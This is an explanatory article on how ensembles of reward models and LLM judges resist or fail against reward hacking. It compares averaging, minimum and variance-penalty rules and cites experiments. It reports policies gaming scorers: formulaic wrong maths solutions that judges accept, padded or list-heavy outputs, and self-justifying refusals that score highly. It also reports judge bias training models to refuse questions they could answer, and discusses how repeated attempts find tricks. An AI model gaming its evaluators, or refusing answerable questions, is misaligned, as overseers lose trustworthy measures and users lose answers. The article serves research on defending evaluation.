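Even blind search finds texts that the ensemble overrates, because the top-scoring text tends to have an error in its favour. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) show that, apart from any fixed bias on the question, an ensemble that averages its scores overrates the best-scoring of K texts by at most √(2v log K) on average. Here v is the variance of one scorer's error divided by the effective number of votes. The table shows the expected overrating, in standard deviations of one scorer's error, if all the texts are equally good and the errors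 are normally distributed.

| Texts tried | One scorer | Five scorers, correlation 0.4 | Five independent scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.81 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.34 | 1.45 |

Five correlated scorers are easier to exploit with 100 attempts than one scorer is with 10. The amount by which the ensemble overrates text grows slowly with the number of attempts, but only because these attempts don't use earlier scores. The limit on this growth applies to an attacker who learns from earlier scores only if those scores don't help predict where the ensemble will err next, and they do help once the attacker has found a weakness.

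### Reward-model ensembles in 2023

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much ensembles reduce reward hacking. A reward model is first pretrained on a large body of general text, then fine-tuned on people's preferences. At each of three model sizes, the team ran the pretraining five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each result five times. They could then compare ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

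In one test, the policy generated 64 summaries of each Reddit post, and a reward model or ensemble selected the best. A larger reward model then compared the selected summary with an unselected one. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs.

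How the models scored one another's picks helps explain the ranking. A single model scored its best of 64 summaries 2.21 points higher than an average one. Models from other pretraining runs scored it only 1.68 points higher, which suggests that at least 0.53 points of the improvement was inflation. Models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 points higher, so their scores revealed less than half of that inflation.

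Reinforcement learning searched further and did more damage. With the smallest reward models, weakening the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score for the summaries in every case:

| Trained against | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Ensemble with different pretraining | −0.34 | −0.82 |

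Ensembles of bigger reward models from different pretraining runs showed no such fall. But the larger model used to check them was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, revealed more reward hacking.

Some errors survived in every ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that doubled in length and copied longer passages, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Policies trained against the ensemble's individual members mostly made the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that such texts are far from anything in the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

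Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used ensembles of five small reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 texts. The ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers had randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance, both cautious ways of combining the scores, produced no reward hacking in this test. In reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a drift penalty of 0.01, while a single model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced its quality considerably.

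A likely explanation for the difference is the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and judge the results. If that model gave long answers higher scores and the five small ones learned to do the same, length would have counted as quality. The errors left to correct were probably closer to random noise, which ensembles are good at removing. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and also examined the texts, so they could find faults that all the reward models shared. More varied members can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues' five models differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and that was the weaker kind of ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' study.

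### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

For scores r₁, …, rₖ, the three rules are:

- mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k
- minimum = the lowest of r₁, …, rₖ
- variance-penalised score = mean − λ × variance of r₁, …, rₖ

Taking the minimum score is the numerical version of requiring a unanimous vote. The variance penalty lowers the score when the scorers disagree. In this invented example, five scorers each give four texts a mark out of 10, and λ is 0.5.

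| Text | Marks | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair answer | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Good answer that one scorer misreads | 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 8 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Bad answer that fools four scorers | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 9 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 9, 9, 8, 9, 9 | 8.8 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

The minimum and the variance penalty stop the attack that fools four scorers, while the mean and the median do not. However, they also score the good answer that was misread below the fair answer. None of the rules stops the attack that fools every scorer.

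Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate a single formula:

score = −β × log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β))

The formula approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is very small. In between, if the scores follow a normal curve, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β). For the bad answer that fools four scorers, β = 1 gives 3.6, close to the variance penalty's 3.7 in the table. At the harsher β = 0.5, the formula gives 2.8, but the variance penalty gives −0.2, which is lower than any of the five marks. A strong variance penalty may therefore punish disagreement more than the scores justify.

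In practice, the rule for combining scores has mattered less than the choice of scorers. In Eisenstein and colleagues' test with 64 summaries, the best ensemble had a win rate of 90.0% with the mean, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. But the mean failed in one of Coste and colleagues' tests, where flipped labels led to reward hacking that the other two rules avoided.

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for using five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a weak language model to each of 120 school maths problems. At least one answer was right on 44 of the problems. Using the mean score picked a right answer on 12 problems, using the minimum or a variance penalty each did so on 13, and using the best single scorer did so on 9. The rule closest to stacking, which weighted the scorers to allow for correlated errors, also picked a right answer on 13. These differences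 could easily be due to chance, though a broader comparison of all the possible ensembles found a small benefit from using five scorers instead of one.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried an alternative that needs only one scorer at marking time. They trained a reward model with several internal sub-networks and then merged these into one. In reinforcement learning, versions of the merged model generally did better than four separate models combined by any of the three rules, although some reward hacking remained.

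### Language models as the scorers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths without showing it the answers. Four language models, including the one in training, each estimated the probability that a solution was correct. The reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply with longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write formulaic solutions that had wrong answers but were accepted by most of the four models.

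This reward averaged the logarithms of the scores, so one very low score reduced it more than it would reduce a plain mean. If three scorers give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the plain mean is 75%, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a score of 31%. The collapse therefore suggests that very low scores had become rare.

Giving the scorer a few correct answers helped more than adding scorers. In a version with a single scorer, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the scorer's prompt for 1% of the problems, which largely prevented the collapse. When they included it for 10%, accuracy remained stable.

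Requiring unanimity didn't solve the problem either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about their answers to maths problems. The share of answers the main model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, on average over three runs. Training directly against the panel's unanimous verdict didn't help.

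The conditions were unusually favourable to reward hacking, because Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the models from writing out their reasoning. When the models could write it out, they were right at least three-quarters of the time, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Zhou also proves that the problem extends beyond unanimity. Suppose one quality of a text, such as how plausible it looks, makes every scorer more likely to accept it. As that quality brings each scorer's probability of accepting the text close to 1, the ensemble's probability also approaches 1, under any rule where an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection. Majority voting and stacking with positive weights both work this way. The proof doesn't cover variance penalties or negative weights, but a variance penalty has no effect when all the scorers agree.

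The defence that worked changed how each scorer marks. Requiring a judge to commit to its own answer before assessing the submitted one cut its false positive rate from 72% to 1.2%. This method is better suited to questions with a single checkable answer than to essays.

Majority voting can also pass on shared errors that have nothing to do with cheating. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with five judges voting on each answer. The judges shared a bias against correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia, and rejected ten or eleven of the twelve in training. The two models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. In runs with a single judge, wrongly accepted answers had little effect beyond the question concerned, but a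 judge's bias towards long answers carried over to new questions. A trick that exploits the form of an answer is therefore more dangerous to an ensemble than a wrong answer accepted by luck, because it can work on every question.

Adding a stronger judge to the ensemble may not protect it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge half its size. The model learned to write a kind of self-justifying refusal that also scored highly with GPT-4.1 and with gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model. The small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI made both of the larger models, so a panel of less closely related judges might have resisted better.

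### Feedback and resubmission

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how much feedback a policy needs to adopt a trick. They planted 14 known tricks in a small language model at controlled rates, then trained it on maths problems with one judge's verdict as the reward. In 12 of 36 runs a trick caught on, after the judge had accepted it between 234 and 804 times. Each time, the first to catch on was the one with the highest value of

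how often the model tries the trick × how often the judge accepts it

By this logic, if an ensemble cuts a trick's acceptance rate from 60% to 6%, the policy needs about ten times as many attempts, so a short training run might end before the trick becomes common. The quality of the scorer also matters. The judge that was hardest to fool, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and no trick became common against it. Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise found less severe hacking when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (rank correlation −0.69, wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14).

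A student needs far less feedback than a policy, because one success is enough and the student can reuse it or share it with others. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming each attempt uses a different trick and the tricks succeed or fail independently. The single-attempt success rates come from the earlier calculations on majority voting.

| Attempts | One scorer | Vote of five, independent failures | Vote of five, 15% of tricks fool every scorer |
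|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 15% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 56% |
| 20 | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The first row applies to an examinee who submits once and sees no score, and an ensemble can help a lot in that case. On a practice website that marks unlimited drafts, the same ensemble mostly delays the point at which a student succeeds in fooling it. These results are calculated rather than observed in real students, who may give up early or share what they find.

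Limiting attempts would restrict the search, but it would also restrict the feedback on drafts that students learn from. An operator could use one set of scorers to mark drafts and another to decide the final grade. The second set should have different origins, because reward models that shared their pretraining failed to detect much of the score inflation in outputs selected using one another. Returning a broad band instead of an exact mark would also give the search less information.

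### What a fair test has to include

Research on image recognition shows why testing an ensemble on a fixed list of attacks isn't enough. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues beat combinations of weak defences with attacks adapted to each combination. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to thirteen published defences, some of them ensembles, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), such attacks work best when people design them by hand for each defence.

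The medical exam study used only fixed attacks, and Maloyan and Namiot don't say whether their automated search ever saw a panel's combined score. A fair test would give the attacker that score, under the same rule the operator uses, and report the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. It should also run the same search against the best single scorer, with the same number of attempts. The search has to continue after the first improvements, because Rentschler and Roberts would have reported a success if they had stopped early.

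The test also needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. If five scorers all give a text 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all five may have overrated it by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone, including any disagreements between them, can't distinguish these cases. Human markers or an answer key are safer than another model as the outside measure. Two reward models that Afrin and Shihab kept out of the ensembles for this purpose agreed only moderately on maths answers (a rank correlation of 0.42) and tended to disagree on open-ended questions (−0.21).

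Finally, the test should count how many honest answers the ensemble wrongly rejects for each type of question. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the overall accuracy and refusal rates did not show that a model had stopped answering nearly all questions of one type.
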